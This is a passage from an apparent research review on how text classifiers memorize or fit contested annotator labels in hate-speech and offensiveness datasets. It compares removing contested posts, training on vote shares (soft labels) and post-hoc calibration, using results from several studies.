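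F1 measures accuracy, so the gains don't show that memorized labels had harmed the classifier. The most helpful removals were in the hard region, where the classifier had seldom predicted the recorded label. A label can still distort a classifier that never learns to predict it, because the label affects the weights at every update.

### Resisted, fitted or never learned

Confidence and variability don't depend on the order of the epochs. If post B's probabilities were reversed, falling from 0.90 to 0.20, the post would occupy the same point on the data map, but the classifier would end training by giving the label a low probability. In the actual order, the classifier ends up fitting the label, which it may have memorized or learned late from other posts.

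Steele (2026), in *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, tracked the loss on sentence pairs with 100 votes each. Over five epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights, RoBERTa's loss on contested pairs fell until the model had fitted them. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, the loss on contested pairs rose by about 0.17, while the loss on pairs with high agreement fell.

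Average loss over the whole run hides this difference. Its correlation with disagreement was 0.43 with full fine-tuning and 0.31 with the smaller of two LoRA settings. Average loss is almost interchangeable with data map confidence, so data maps of both models would show lower confidence on contested items. But only the fully fine-tuned model could have memorized many of those items' labels, because the LoRA model's predictions were moving away from them.

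As with images, memorization can begin late in training. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, trained BERT to find names of people, places and organizations in text after randomly changing some of the labels. BERT learned most items in the first epochs, learned nothing new in the third and fourth, and then began to memorize the wrong labels. A record that ended after the fourth epoch would have shown low confidence in those labels and no sign that BERT would later memorize them. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), small networks had memorized at most 3% of the randomly changed labels by epoch 5. They began memorizing around epochs 10 to 12 and had memorized at least 96% by epoch 200.

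Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024), in *NoiseBench*, also studied name recognition, but their model fitted real labelling errors immediately and simulated ones only later. They call this immediate memorization, but the model may have learned the errors from similar examples, as Lim and colleagues' image networks did. The test scores fit that explanation, because errors that were only stored one by one wouldn't carry over to new text. When experts' errors affected 5.5% of the training labels, F1 on clean test data fell from 94.0 to 89.8. At a similar rate, simulated errors lowered it only to 93.7.

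A classifier may take several epochs to memorize a minority label that a random panel gave a contested post, but it may fit labels that reflect a shared view almost at once.

### What longer records would add

A longer record would show whether the classifier eventually fits the contested labels it does not fit in the first five epochs. Dankers and Titov's models fitted nearly all their training labels within 50 epochs, so a run of similar length on SBIC or Multi-Domain Agreement should be long enough. Researchers should keep the whole curve for each post, because the average does not show the order of events.

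Testing whether a classifier has memorized the labels it fits requires comparing it with classifiers that didn't train on the same posts. One design that takes relatively little compute divides the data into five parts and trains five classifiers, each without one part. Every post then has four curves from classifiers that trained on it and one from a classifier that didn't. If a gap opens between the four curves and the fifth, it would show when the classifiers start to memorize the label. One held-out curve is too noisy to judge a single post, but averages over thousands of posts with the same level of annotator agreement would be fairly precise.

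Ethayarajh and colleagues developed a measure for held-out items that would suit the fifth curve. It compares the classifier's probability for the recorded label with the probability from a model that has learned only how common each label is:

$$\log_2 p(\text{label given text}) - \log_2 p(\text{label}).$$

If half of all posts are offensive and the classifier gives a post labeled "offensive" a 0.2 probability of being so, the result is −1.3 bits, because the text lowered the probability of the recorded label. On SNLI, the average of this measure had dropped clearly by the tenth epoch, although accuracy on new items had barely declined. The measure could therefore show that a safety classifier is becoming less certain of the right answers on new posts before its decisions change.

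The record should also start within the first epoch. If classifiers learn a shared misreading as quickly as Merdjanovska and colleagues' model learned human errors, they may already assign the mistaken label a high probability by the end of that epoch. Saving the probability every hundred updates, as Steele did, would show whether it was ever low.

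## Experiments that remove or isolate contested training data

Researchers can test more directly what contested labels do to a classifier by removing them from its training data or by training it only on them. Dataset creators also have to decide whether to keep contested items. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counts 48 whose creators used a simple majority vote, 27 whose creators called in more annotators and nine whose creators discarded the contested items. The experiments that remove or isolate contested data measure accuracy on new posts, mostly as F1 scores, and none measures memorization.

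### Equal training sets at each level of agreement

For *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) built the Multi-Domain Agreement dataset from tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 US election and Black Lives Matter. They used five classifiers to select a mix of clear and difficult tweets, then had five American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk label each one as offensive or not. To limit careless work, they dropped workers who scored below 70% on tweets that three linguists had agreed about. Of the 10,753 tweets, 43% received a unanimous label, 29% a 4-1 vote and 28% a 3-2 vote. Many of the 3-2 tweets lacked context, expressed anger at nobody in particular or asked rhetorical questions.

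The team drew 900 training tweets from each level of agreement, with 300 on each topic and equal numbers of offensive and inoffensive ones. They trained BERT on each set and tested it on tweets from all three levels. It scored 74.6 out of 100 after training on unanimous tweets, 73.4 after training on tweets that split annotators 4-1, and 63.9 after training on those that split them 3-2. The three sets had the same size, topic mix and class balance, so these factors can't explain why the 3-2 set produced a score about ten points lower.

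However, the 3-2 labels weren't arbitrary. When the team replaced them with random labels, the score fell from 63.9 to 50.5. Adding the 3-2 tweets to the rest of the training data also lowered the score only slightly, from 75.5 without them to 74.5 with all 2,700 tweets.

The results look different when divided by the agreement level of the test tweets:

| Training tweets | Tested on 5-0 | Tested on 4-1 | Tested on 3-2 |
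|---|---|---|---|
| 900 with 5-0 votes | 84.7 | 76.3 | 55.2 |
| 900 with 3-2 votes | 66.2 | 63.9 | 56.7 |
| 1,800 with 5-0 or 4-1 votes | 86.0 | 76.8 | 57.4 |

Even the classifier trained only on tweets that split annotators 3-2 did better on unanimous ones, so unanimous tweets are easier to classify whatever the training data. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) found that the performance of several other models also declined as annotators disagreed more.

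Much of the decline may come from the accuracy ceiling. If all levels of public support are equally common, a unanimous vote of five matches the population's majority view 98% of the time, but a 3-2 vote matches it only 66% of the time. A classifier that always gave the majority view would therefore lose 33 points of accuracy between the first column and the last, compared with the 29 points lost by the best classifier in the table.

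Leonardelli and colleagues conclude that training on tweets with high or mild agreement works better in all cases, even for classifying contested tweets. But the classifier that did best on contested tweets had twice as much training data as the one trained on tweets with 3-2 votes. With equal amounts of data, training on 3-2 tweets gave slightly better results on contested tweets than training on unanimous ones (56.7 versus 55.2). If the test set had about 300 tweets at each agreement level, as the team's 75-25 split suggests, this difference is about four or five tweets and could easily be chance.

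### How filtering the test set raises accuracy

Suppose a test set has 700 agreed posts and 300 contested ones, and a classifier gets 630 of the agreed posts and 180 of the contested posts right. Its accuracy is 81%. If a researcher now deletes the contested posts from the test set, accuracy rises to 630 out of 700, or 90%, although the classifier is exactly the same. In general, the rise is

$$s\,(a_{\text{agreed}} - a_{\text{contested}}),$$

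where $s$ is the contested share of the test set and the two $a$ terms are the classifier's accuracies on each kind of post. Here it is 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.6), or 9 points.

A test set can also make a competition look easier than the task if annotators agree on most of its items. Most teams at OffensEval 2020, a contest in detecting offensive tweets, scored above 90. Leonardelli and colleagues collected five new votes for each of 1,173 English test tweets and found that 76% were unanimous and only 10% were 3-2. The 81 submitted systems they

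 evaluated averaged 91.5 on the unanimous tweets and 65.6 on the 3-2 ones. With equal numbers of tweets at each level of agreement, the average would have been about 80 instead of 88.

Two preprints from November 2025 compare majority with unanimous labels in HateXplain. *The Reliability Fallacy* (2025) merges "hate speech" and "offensive" into one toxic label, while *More Than a Model* (2025) uses both the merged label and the original three labels. Each makes one version of the dataset with majority labels and another with only the posts on which all three annotators agreed. Each then splits the two versions separately into training, tuning and test posts, so the test set is filtered along with the training set. ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, was the best model in every condition.

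The last column below estimates how much ALBERT would have gained from filtering only the test set. The estimate is based on a BERT classifier that Muhumuza and colleagues trained on all the majority labels. It was right on 80.1% of the test posts that annotators agreed on but only 57.9% of the contested ones, a gap of 22.2 points.

| Labels | Share of posts removed | F1, majority version | F1, unanimous version | Gain | Expected from test filtering |
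|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 31.7% | 74.47 | 81.26 | 6.79 | 7.0 |
| Three | 48.8% | 68.94 | 81.65 | 12.71 | 10.8 |

The estimates are rough, because they apply one BERT classifier's accuracy gap to another model's F1 scores, and to the two-label task. But they suggest that cleaner training labels explain little of the rise in scores. In the three-label task, filtering also cut the share of posts labeled "offensive" from 28% to 18%. Muhumuza and colleagues' classifier missed that label most often on contested posts, so the smaller share would raise the average score further.

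Both preprints attribute the gain to better labels, and both rule out dataset size as the cause by drawing a random sample of the majority version the same size as the unanimous one. ALBERT scored about the same on this sample as on the full majority version. However, the sample's test posts still included contested ones, so the control doesn't rule out an easier test as the cause of the gain.

*More Than a Model* also reports that disagreement does nearly twice as much harm with three labels as with two. This could be another effect of filtering, which removes about half the posts in the three-label task and a third in the two-label task. The difference is 3,916 posts that all three annotators considered toxic but didn't all put in the same category.

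The researchers could have settled the matter without retraining any of the preprints' classifiers, by scoring the majority-trained ALBERT on the unanimous posts in its test set and comparing it with an ALBERT trained on unanimous labels and tested on the same posts.

### Contested Turkish tweets on two test sets

In *Dealing with Annotator Disagreement in Hate Speech Classification*, Dehghan, Sen and Yanikoglu (2025) tested the same classifier on filtered and unfiltered data. They used 11,021 Turkish tweets about subjects such as refugees and the Israel-Palestine conflict. Three annotators rated each tweet's hatefulness from 0 to 10 and assigned it to one or more of six categories, from no hate speech to threats.

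In one experiment, the team trained a Turkish version of BERT to predict each tweet's average rating, then converted its predictions into "hate" or "no hate". When trained only on tweets that every annotator's rating put in the same category, the model scored 89.57 on test tweets with the same agreement and 77.88 on all test tweets. A model trained on all the data scored 78.44 on all test tweets. Removing contested tweets from the test set therefore raised the first model's score by almost 12 points, while removing them from the training data lowered the score on all test tweets by about half a point.

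The team also compared ways of turning the annotators' categories into a hard label. These are the F1 scores when the categories are reduced to "hate" and "no hate":

| Training tweets | Unanimous test tweets | Test tweets with a clear majority |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous only | 88.02 | 73.20 |
| Clear majority, including unanimous | 85.13 | 83.18 |
| All, with ties labelled "no hate" | 90.56 | 82.23 |
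| All, with ties labelled "hate" | 83.47 | 83.63 |

Removing contested tweets lowers the score by 10 points on Dehghan and colleagues' broader test set. If they had filtered the training and test data together, as the HateXplain preprints did, they would have compared 88.02 with 83.18 and concluded that removal helps.

But the unanimous training set was the smallest, and it excluded some tweets that the annotators agreed on. A tweet counted as unanimous only if all three annotators chose the same single category, so a tweet that all three considered both an insult and a threat was left out. This made hateful tweets scarcer in the unanimous set, which may explain part of the 10-point loss.

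The rule for ties matters because an annotator who ticks two kinds of hate casts two votes for "hate" under the paper's formula. If the other two annotators find no hate, the result is a 2-2 tie, and labelling the tweet "no hate" matches the majority view. This rule gave the best score on unanimous tweets, though Dehghan and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between training runs.

### Whether to remove contested posts

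The main argument for removal is that contested labels are unreliable. With three annotators, a lone dissent may be a wrong click, which is why *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) uses only items with at least four annotations. Adding annotators doesn't solve the problem if individuals contradict themselves. For *Handling Disagreement in Hate Speech Modelling* (2022), Kralj Novak, Scantamburlo and colleagues had trained annotators label some Slovenian tweets twice. Two annotators disagreed on 21% of tweets, and a single annotator changed their own answer on 12%. More than half of the disagreement may therefore reflect unstable judgments instead of lasting differences between people.

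Removing contested posts from the training data can also slightly improve a classifier's score on an unfiltered test, as Leonardelli and colleagues found with a one-point gain. CONELA produced larger gains, but it removed only some contested posts, chosen by how a classifier had learned them.

The strongest objection to removing contested posts is that they help a classifier learn where to draw the line. On a severity scale from 0 to 10, everyone might consider posts below 3 harmless and posts above 7 harmful. A classifier trained only on those agreed posts could draw its line anywhere between 3 and 7, the range where moderators need the most help, and still fit every label. Majority labels on the posts in between are individually unreliable, but together they move the line toward the point where opinion is evenly divided.

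Removing contested items also affects some kinds of harm more than others. *Multilingual Hate Speech Modeling by Leveraging Inter-Annotator Disagreement* (Grigor, Evkoski and Kralj Novak, 2024) used the English, Italian and Slovenian data from Kralj Novak and colleagues, where two annotators labelled each comment or tweet. By the paper's label counts, deleting every contested item discards 16% of the "acceptable" labels but 40% of the "violent" ones and 52% of the "inappropriate" ones, the category for vulgar language without a target.

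They trained one multilingual model on the agreed items and another on all items with both annotators' labels, and tested both on unfiltered data. Removal was slightly better overall, with an average F1 of 81.16 against 80.78. On violent speech, it was worse in all three languages:

| Language | Contested items removed | Both labels kept |
|---|---|---|
| English | 27.27 | 27.82 |
| Italian | 38.78 | 44.97 |
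| Slovenian | 15.50 | 24.79 |

The overall score doesn't show this loss because violent speech is so rare. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the second training set contained every agreed item twice, so over three epochs its model trained on each of these items six times instead of three. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that the extra training may have helped with the rare categories.

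An operator who mainly wants to catch threats has more reason to keep contested posts in the training data than one who wants the highest average score. The test set should include them either way, because the operator will have to make decisions about such posts.

### Correcting labels instead of deleting posts

Noise correction keeps every post but gives less weight to suspicious labels. Networks tend to fit wrong labels last, so the usual methods treat a high loss early in training as a sign of a wrong label. In *Noise Correction on Subjective Datasets*, Jinadu and Ding (2023) point out that on subjective data a high loss may just as well indicate a minority opinion.

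Their model predicts each annotator's label separately. It uses the loss to estimate a probability $w$ that the label is wrong, then trains on a mixture of the recorded label, with weight $1-w$, and its own current prediction, with weight $\psi w$. The researcher chooses $\psi$, which sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose an annotator called a post hateful, the model gives that answer a probability of 0.2, and $w$ is 0.6. With $\psi = 0.5$, the recorded label has weight 0.4 and the prediction 0.3, so the loss is lowest when the model gives "hateful" a probability of

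$$\frac{0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.2}{0.4 + 0.3} \approx 0.66.$$

With $\psi = 1$, this falls to 0.52, compared with 1 without correction. The method therefore softens an unusual label without removing it, but it treats mistakes and sincere dissent the same way.

Jinadu and Ding tested this on posts from Gab and on emotion labels for Reddit comments. On the Gab posts, correction raised the F1 score of the model with separate annotators from 45.6 to 50.3, measured against majority labels. The standard deviations were about 3 points, so the improvement is uncertain. Loss was also a poor guide to whether a label matched the majority. On Gab, 55% of labels in the low-loss group did, compared with 49% in the high-loss group. A method that relies on this difference will leave many minority labels unchanged and change many majority ones.

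The setting of $\psi$ affected diversity as intended. As $\psi$ rose from 0.25 to 1, the variance between the predictions for different annotators fell from 14.4% to 13.0% on the Gab data. Accuracy was highest at $\psi = 0.5$, but Jinadu and Ding offer no rule for choosing the value on a new dataset.

### What removal can imply about memorization

As with CONELA, a gain from removing contested posts doesn't show that the classifier had memorized them. The memorization score measures the effect of leaving out one post at a time, while these experiments leave out thousands. If annotators misread many posts in the same way, such as by taking an in-group phrase for an insult, each post has a memorization score near zero, but removing all of them could still change how the classifier treats the phrase. Conversely, removing an isolated post whose label was memorized may have no measurable effect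 on the test score.

Leonardelli and colleagues' comparison of equal-sized training sets provides the closest evidence about memorization. The classifier trained on 3-2 tweets scored 56.7 on new 3-2 tweets, and the one trained on unanimous tweets scored 84.7 on new unanimous tweets. With balanced classes, these scores roughly equal the average probability that a classifier predicts a tweet's label when that tweet is left out of training, 0.57 and 0.85. The classifiers trained for 15 epochs, and in experiments by Tänzer and colleagues, BERT began to memorize wrong labels after about four. If both classifiers fitted all their training labels, subtracting these probabilities from 1 gives an average memorization score of about 0.43 for the contested tweets and 0.15 for the unanimous ones, compared with 0.5 for random labels.

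But if the classifier fitted only 80% of the contested labels, their average score would be 0.23. Leonardelli and colleagues report accuracy only on test tweets. Anyone who repeats their experiment could narrow this range with almost no extra work by also recording accuracy on the training tweets at each level of agreement.

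## Experiments that train on the spread of annotators' votes

Developers can train a classifier on soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each answer, instead of deleting contested posts or reducing each one to a hard label, the majority answer. Experiments that compare soft and hard labels measure accuracy, confidence, and the distance between the classifier's probabilities and the votes. None reports memorization scores, but the loss function shows that memorizing lowers a classifier's loss much less when the labels are soft.

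### The loss on a post with a 3-2 vote

Suppose three of five annotators call a post harmful, and a classifier gives "harmful" the probability $p$. With the hard label, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$, which keeps falling as $p$ approaches 1. With the soft label, it is

$$L(p) = -0.6\log p - 0.4\log(1-p).$$

The slope of this curve is $-0.6/p + 0.4/(1-p)$, which is zero only at $p = 0.6$. With natural logarithms the loss there is 0.673, and it rises on both sides:

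| Probability of "harmful" | Loss with the hard label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.673 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.984 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.848 |

The soft-label loss can't reach zero, because part of it doesn't depend on the classifier. If $q_k$ is the share of votes for label $k$ and $p_k$ the classifier's probability, then

$$-\sum_k q_k\log p_k = -\sum_k q_k\log q_k + \sum_k q_k\log\frac{q_k}{p_k}.$$

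The first term on the right is the entropy of the votes, which is zero for a unanimous vote and highest for an even split. For a 3-2 vote it is 0.673. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the classifier's probabilities equal the vote shares. For the same 3-2 vote, it is 1.175 at $p = 0.99$. Researchers often report the KL divergence because it leaves out the entropy, which no classifier can reduce.

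### First results on photographs and ordinary text

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected about 51 judgments for each of 10,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10. They trained eight kinds of image network on the share of votes each category received (soft labels) and also on single labels. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images. On less familiar images, such as zebras that the network should label as horses, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. The networks trained on soft labels were far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

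In *Beyond Black & White*, Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues (2021) trained language networks to predict the soft label as a second task alongside the usual label. Accuracy at identifying parts of speech rose from 85.7% to at most 86.8%. They suggest that the second task reduces overfitting, but they don't compare accuracy on training and test data.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, come closer to testing that suggestion. They compared the two kinds of label on difficult photographs, pairs of sentences and judgments of politeness. Soft labels lowered the KL divergence to the annotators' votes on all three. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction of 32%, but their figures for the individual datasets give reductions of 32%, 13% and 16%, which average about 20%. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence pairs and hardly changed on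 the other two.

The loss on held-out items also started to rise later in training with soft labels, which Singh and colleagues interpret as less overfitting. Some of the delay may come from the learning rate, which was set ten times lower for the soft-label model on two of the three datasets. Loss can also rise because a model grows more overconfident on new items, whether or not it has memorized the training items. None of the three datasets is about harm.

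### Memorizing the votes

Five votes are a small sample. If 60% of all possible annotators would call a post harmful, the standard error of the share in a random panel of five is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{5}} \approx 0.22.$$

If 60% of people consider a post harmful, only 35% of randomly drawn five-person panels will vote 3-2 for "harmful". Another 26% will vote 4-1 for it, and 23% will vote 3-2 against it. A soft label therefore reflects both public opinion and the chance selection of annotators, and a classifier can memorize both. If it outputs 0.8 for a post that it trained on with a 4-1 vote, but would have output 0.6 without training on that post, it has memorized a sampling error of 0.2.

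Memorizing a soft label reduces the loss much less than memorizing a hard one. If 60% of annotators would call each of many similar posts harmful, and each post gets its own random panel of five, about 68% of the posts get the hard label "harmful". A classifier that makes the same prediction for all of them reaches its lowest average loss, 0.62, by predicting 0.68, while one that memorizes every label can reduce the loss to zero. With soft labels, the lowest average loss is 0.67 for a single shared prediction and 0.56 for a classifier that memorizes every panel's vote. Memorization lowers the training loss by 0.62 with hard labels but by only 0.12 with soft ones, and it doesn't help on new posts in either case.

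Xu, Theune and Braun (2024), in *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification*, provide rare figures for how closely a classifier fits soft labels about harm. They trained BERT on the vote shares for 7,000 tweets, and separately on those for 2,501 messages that people had sent to chatbots:

| Data | Loss on training items | Loss on test items |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech in tweets | 0.761 | 0.764 |
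| Abuse of chatbots | 0.886 | 0.983 |

As with Feldman's result for accuracy, the expected gap between training and test loss is the average amount by which training on an item lowers the loss on that item. By this measure, BERT memorized almost nothing on average about the votes on tweets, but it memorized something about the votes on chatbot messages. Xu and colleagues attribute the memorization to the small size of the chatbot dataset. The two datasets also differ in subject and number of labels, and the averages don't show whether the memorized items were the contested ones. Reporting the same two losses for a BERT trained on majority labels would have made a useful comparison.

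*Same Target, Different Basins* tests a way to make the votes harder to memorize. For each of 8,000 images from Peterson and colleagues' collection, it draws five votes at random and gives the network one vote per epoch instead of the fixed soft label, so the average target over time is the same. The loss against the full set of votes was 0.565 when the network cycled through the five votes and 0.586 with the soft label. The gain tended to be larger for images whose five votes were unrepresentative, which would be expected if the network had been memorizing sampling errors. But this tendency was weak, and none of the individual gains was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

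A related test used the full vote shares. The loss was 0.503 when the network got a freshly drawn label for every image in each epoch, and 0.669 when each image kept the same label for 50 epochs. Fifty epochs give the network time to memorize a fixed label, but the test didn't measure how well the network fitted its training labels.

### HateXplain's contested posts

Muhumuza and colleagues compared three BERT classifiers on HateXplain. They trained one on majority labels, one on soft labels, and one with a separate output for each of 106 annotators, then averaged the probabilities from those outputs. The last column below covers mistakes on boundary posts, where annotators' votes were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive".

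| Trained on | Accuracy on agreed posts | Accuracy on contested posts | Confidence when wrong on boundary posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.710 |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.648 |
| Each annotator's labels | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.495 |

They conclude that all three methods fail on contested posts and that only changes to annotation, such as replacing the labels with a graded scale of harm, can solve the problem.

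The accuracy figures don't justify such a strong conclusion, because predictions for each contested post are scored against that post's own 2-1 vote. If there were two labels, the calculation used for Leonardelli and colleagues' tweets would have a 2-1 vote match the population's majority view 69% of the time and a unanimous vote 94% of the time, a gap of 25 points. The actual gap in accuracy was 22 points with both majority and soft labels. HateXplain has three labels, so the comparison is rough, but the accuracy ceiling predicts a gap of about this size.

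Accuracy is also the wrong test of soft labels. When annotators split 2-1 on a post, the hard and soft labels favour the same answer and differ only in how much probability the classifier should give it. Soft labels should bring the classifiers' probabilities closer to the annotators' votes, but Muhumuza and colleagues don't report the distance between the two.

They do report how often each classifier chose the dissenting annotator's label on contested posts. For the majority-label classifier this was 29.1%. Together with the 57.9% that matched the majority, that leaves 13% of posts on which it chose a label that no annotator had chosen. The remainder is 11.5% for soft labels and 14.8% for the model of individual annotators. These are clearer failures than siding with one annotator against two, and they are much rarer than the 42% to 45% error rates suggest. (The paper also says that about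 70% of predictions on contested posts matched the majority, which is inconsistent with its own accuracy figures.)

The model of individual annotators does have a real weakness on contested posts with the majority label "offensive". Its accuracy on these posts was 24.5%, compared with 45.4% for the classifier trained on majority labels. Both were scored on the same posts against the same labels, so unreliable scoring labels can't explain the difference.

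The confidence figures are also hard to interpret because they cover only the posts each classifier got wrong. Suppose opinion divides 65-35 on every boundary post and a classifier gives the more popular label a probability of 0.65. The classifier is perfectly calibrated, but it will be wrong on the posts where the panel voted the other way, and its average confidence on those errors will be 0.65. The soft-label classifier's 0.648 could therefore be appropriate. Judging whether a classifier is overconfident also requires its confidence on the posts it got right.

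Muhumuza and colleagues also examined whether carelessness explains the disagreement on boundary posts. HateXplain's annotators highlighted the words that justified their label, so the team measured the overlap between two annotators by dividing the number of words both highlighted by the number at least one highlighted. The overlap averaged 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same label, a difference well within chance. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words but chose different labels.

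That suggests annotators noticed the same language but set different thresholds for hate speech. It doesn't rule out carelessness, because slurs stand out and even a hurried annotator would probably highlight them. If thresholds differ, many of the labels depend on who was on the panel, and these classifiers may not have learned those labels because they trained for only three epochs.

### Calibration after training

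In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) did measure the distance to the votes. They used 106,618 Instagram comments, each rated by five workers as not cyberbullying, mild, moderate or severe. At least three workers considered 11,310 of them cyberbullying, and 9,553 of those had a single most common severity level. All five workers chose the same level for only 392 of the 9,553, or 4.1%. Agreement was higher across the whole dataset because the workers mostly agreed on the harmless comments, which were far more numerous.

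The team trained two versions of a classifier that differed only in their training target. One learned the majority severity level, and the other learned the share of votes for each level. They trained a language model called DeBERTa ten times, each time leaving out a tenth of the comment threads for testing. Their main measure is the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the classifier's probabilities and the vote shares. If three annotators call a comment mild and two call it moderate, a classifier that gives "mild" 0.99 and "moderate" 0.01 scores 0.30.

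The two versions had similar F1 scores, 0.685 for majority labels and 0.696 for vote shares. Their Brier scores differed much more, at 0.294 and 0.155.

Most of that difference disappeared when the team calibrated the majority-label classifier without retraining it. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides all the classifier's raw scores by one number, $T$, before converting them to probabilities. With two labels and $T = 3$, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.82. A more flexible method recombines the three log-probabilities using 12 adjustable numbers. The team fitted these numbers either to majority labels or to the votes.

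| Version | Brier score | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.294 | 0% |
| The same, with temperature scaling | 0.182 | 50% |
| The same, with 12 numbers fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| The same, with 12 numbers fitted to votes | 0.144 | 67% |
| Trained on vote shares, with 12 numbers fitted to votes | 0.137 | 70% |

After calibration, the classifier trained on majority labels scored 0.144, which was closer to the annotators' votes than the uncalibrated classifier trained on vote shares, which scored 0.155. Training on vote shares and then calibrating improved the score by only another 0.007, but this gain appeared with all five sets of random starting conditions that the team tried.

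The percentages depend on an estimate that even a model with perfect knowledge of public opinion would score 0.069, because it couldn't predict how each five-person panel would happen to vote. The estimate treats the recorded shares as the true ones, which tends to make it too low because small panels usually look less divided than the population. The standard correction for five votes multiplies the estimate by 5/4, to 0.086, which would raise the share for calibration with votes from 67% to about 72%.

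Fixed rules for softening the majority label also worked well. One rule gives each level less probability the further it is from the majority label, so every comment with the majority label "mild" gets 67% for "mild", 24% for "moderate" and 9% for "severe". A classifier trained on these targets scored 0.167 before calibration and 0.143 after it, although its training data contained no information about how annotators had split on any particular comment. It probably did well because when two annotators disagreed, they chose adjacent levels 69% of the time.

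Calibration closed less of the gap on ConvAbuse, the dataset of chatbot messages that Xu and colleagues used. Temperature scaling closed 27% of it, the more flexible method 22%, and training on vote shares 32%. On EPIC, a dataset about irony, the figures were 63%, 63% and 67%. On both datasets, temperature scaling alone achieved most of the improvement that the best method did, but on ConvAbuse even the best method closed less than a third of the gap.

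The choice of method made little difference to decisions about severe comments. After calibration, the two versions chose different top labels for 19% of comments but disagreed on whether a comment was severe for only 2%. On the 487 comments that a majority of annotators labeled severe, the majority-label version's predictions were slightly closer to the annotators' votes, though only in six of the ten test sets.

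### Which comments are contested

A classifier can have a good average score without knowing which comments divide people. Label smoothing, a common remedy for overconfidence, shows why. It replaces the hard label $y$ with the target

$$t_k = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{1}[k=y] + \frac{\alpha}{K},$$

where $K$ is the number of labels, $\alpha$ sets the amount of smoothing, and the bracket term is 1 for the recorded label and 0 for the others. With three labels and $\alpha = 0.3$, the targets are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, whether the vote was unanimous or nearly tied.

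Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, compared label smoothing with real votes on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. These are the KL divergences on test pairs, divided into thirds by how much people disagreed:

| Training target | Least contested | Middle | Most contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
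| Label smoothing, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Label smoothing, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Vote shares | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

Heavy smoothing fits the most contested pairs best, but it makes the classifier far too unsure about the clear ones. Kohli also correlated the entropy of each prediction with the entropy of the votes, to see whether the classifier was least certain where people disagreed most. The correlation was 0.49 when the classifier was trained on majority labels, between 0.45 and 0.49 with five levels of smoothing, and 0.64 when it was trained on vote shares. Temperature scaling hardly changed it.

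The same experiment on the larger DICES set of 990 conversations gave a correlation of 0.44 when training on majority labels and 0.77 when training on the shares of 58 votes. Training on five votes per conversation gave 0.67. This was 93% of the possible improvement in KL divergence but only 69% of the improvement in the correlation, since it takes more votes to tell a 70-30 split from a 90-10 one than to find the majority. Kohli calls this test exploratory.

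Bisharat and colleagues found almost no such effect. On their Instagram comments, the classifier's entropy had a correlation of 0.116 with the annotators' entropy when it was trained on majority labels and 0.117 when it was trained on vote shares. Both versions did worst on unanimous comments, with Brier scores above 0.3, because they were too uncertain about them.

Five votes are a noisy measure of how divided people are, and the noise lowers any correlation with them. In Kohli's data, the entropy of three votes correlated at 0.44 with the entropy of all 100, and the entropy of ten votes at 0.74. But even if that noise halved the correlation on Instagram, the true value would be only about 0.23. The selection of comments may explain more, because Bisharat and colleagues excluded everything that most annotators considered harmless. The remaining comments were all abusive, and the classifier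 had to distinguish those whose severity annotators disagreed about from those whose severity they agreed on.

Knowing which comments divided annotators helped little in choosing comments for human review. When the vote-trained classifier sent the 30% of comments it was least confident about to human reviewers, it was right on 77.0% of the rest. Choosing the comments by the annotators' actual disagreement gave 75.0%, and combining the two criteria gave 77.2%.

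### If calibration is enough, did memorization do any harm?

Calibration can't remove a memorized label. Temperature scaling never changes which answer has the highest probability, so a classifier that has memorized the label "severe" for a comment will still choose it, but with less confidence. The more flexible method can change the top answer, but it applies the same rule to every comment, and its 12 numbers can't store anything about individual comments. Fitting those numbers to one vote per comment worked as well as fitting them to all five, with a Brier score of 0.146 in both cases.

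Every score in these comparisons comes from threads the classifier hadn't trained on, so the scores don't measure how many training labels it memorized. They do suggest a limit on how much that memorization affected predictions for new comments. If memorized labels had pushed some predictions for similar comments up and others down, calibration couldn't have repaired them, because it applies a single rule to every prediction. Training on vote shares, which leaves less to gain from memorizing, should then have clearly beaten calibration, but its advantage was only 0.007. Most of the damage that majority labels did to these predictions was therefore general overconfidence. But a classifier trained on vote shares can also memorize sampling errors, so the two versions may share some damage that this comparison can't detect.

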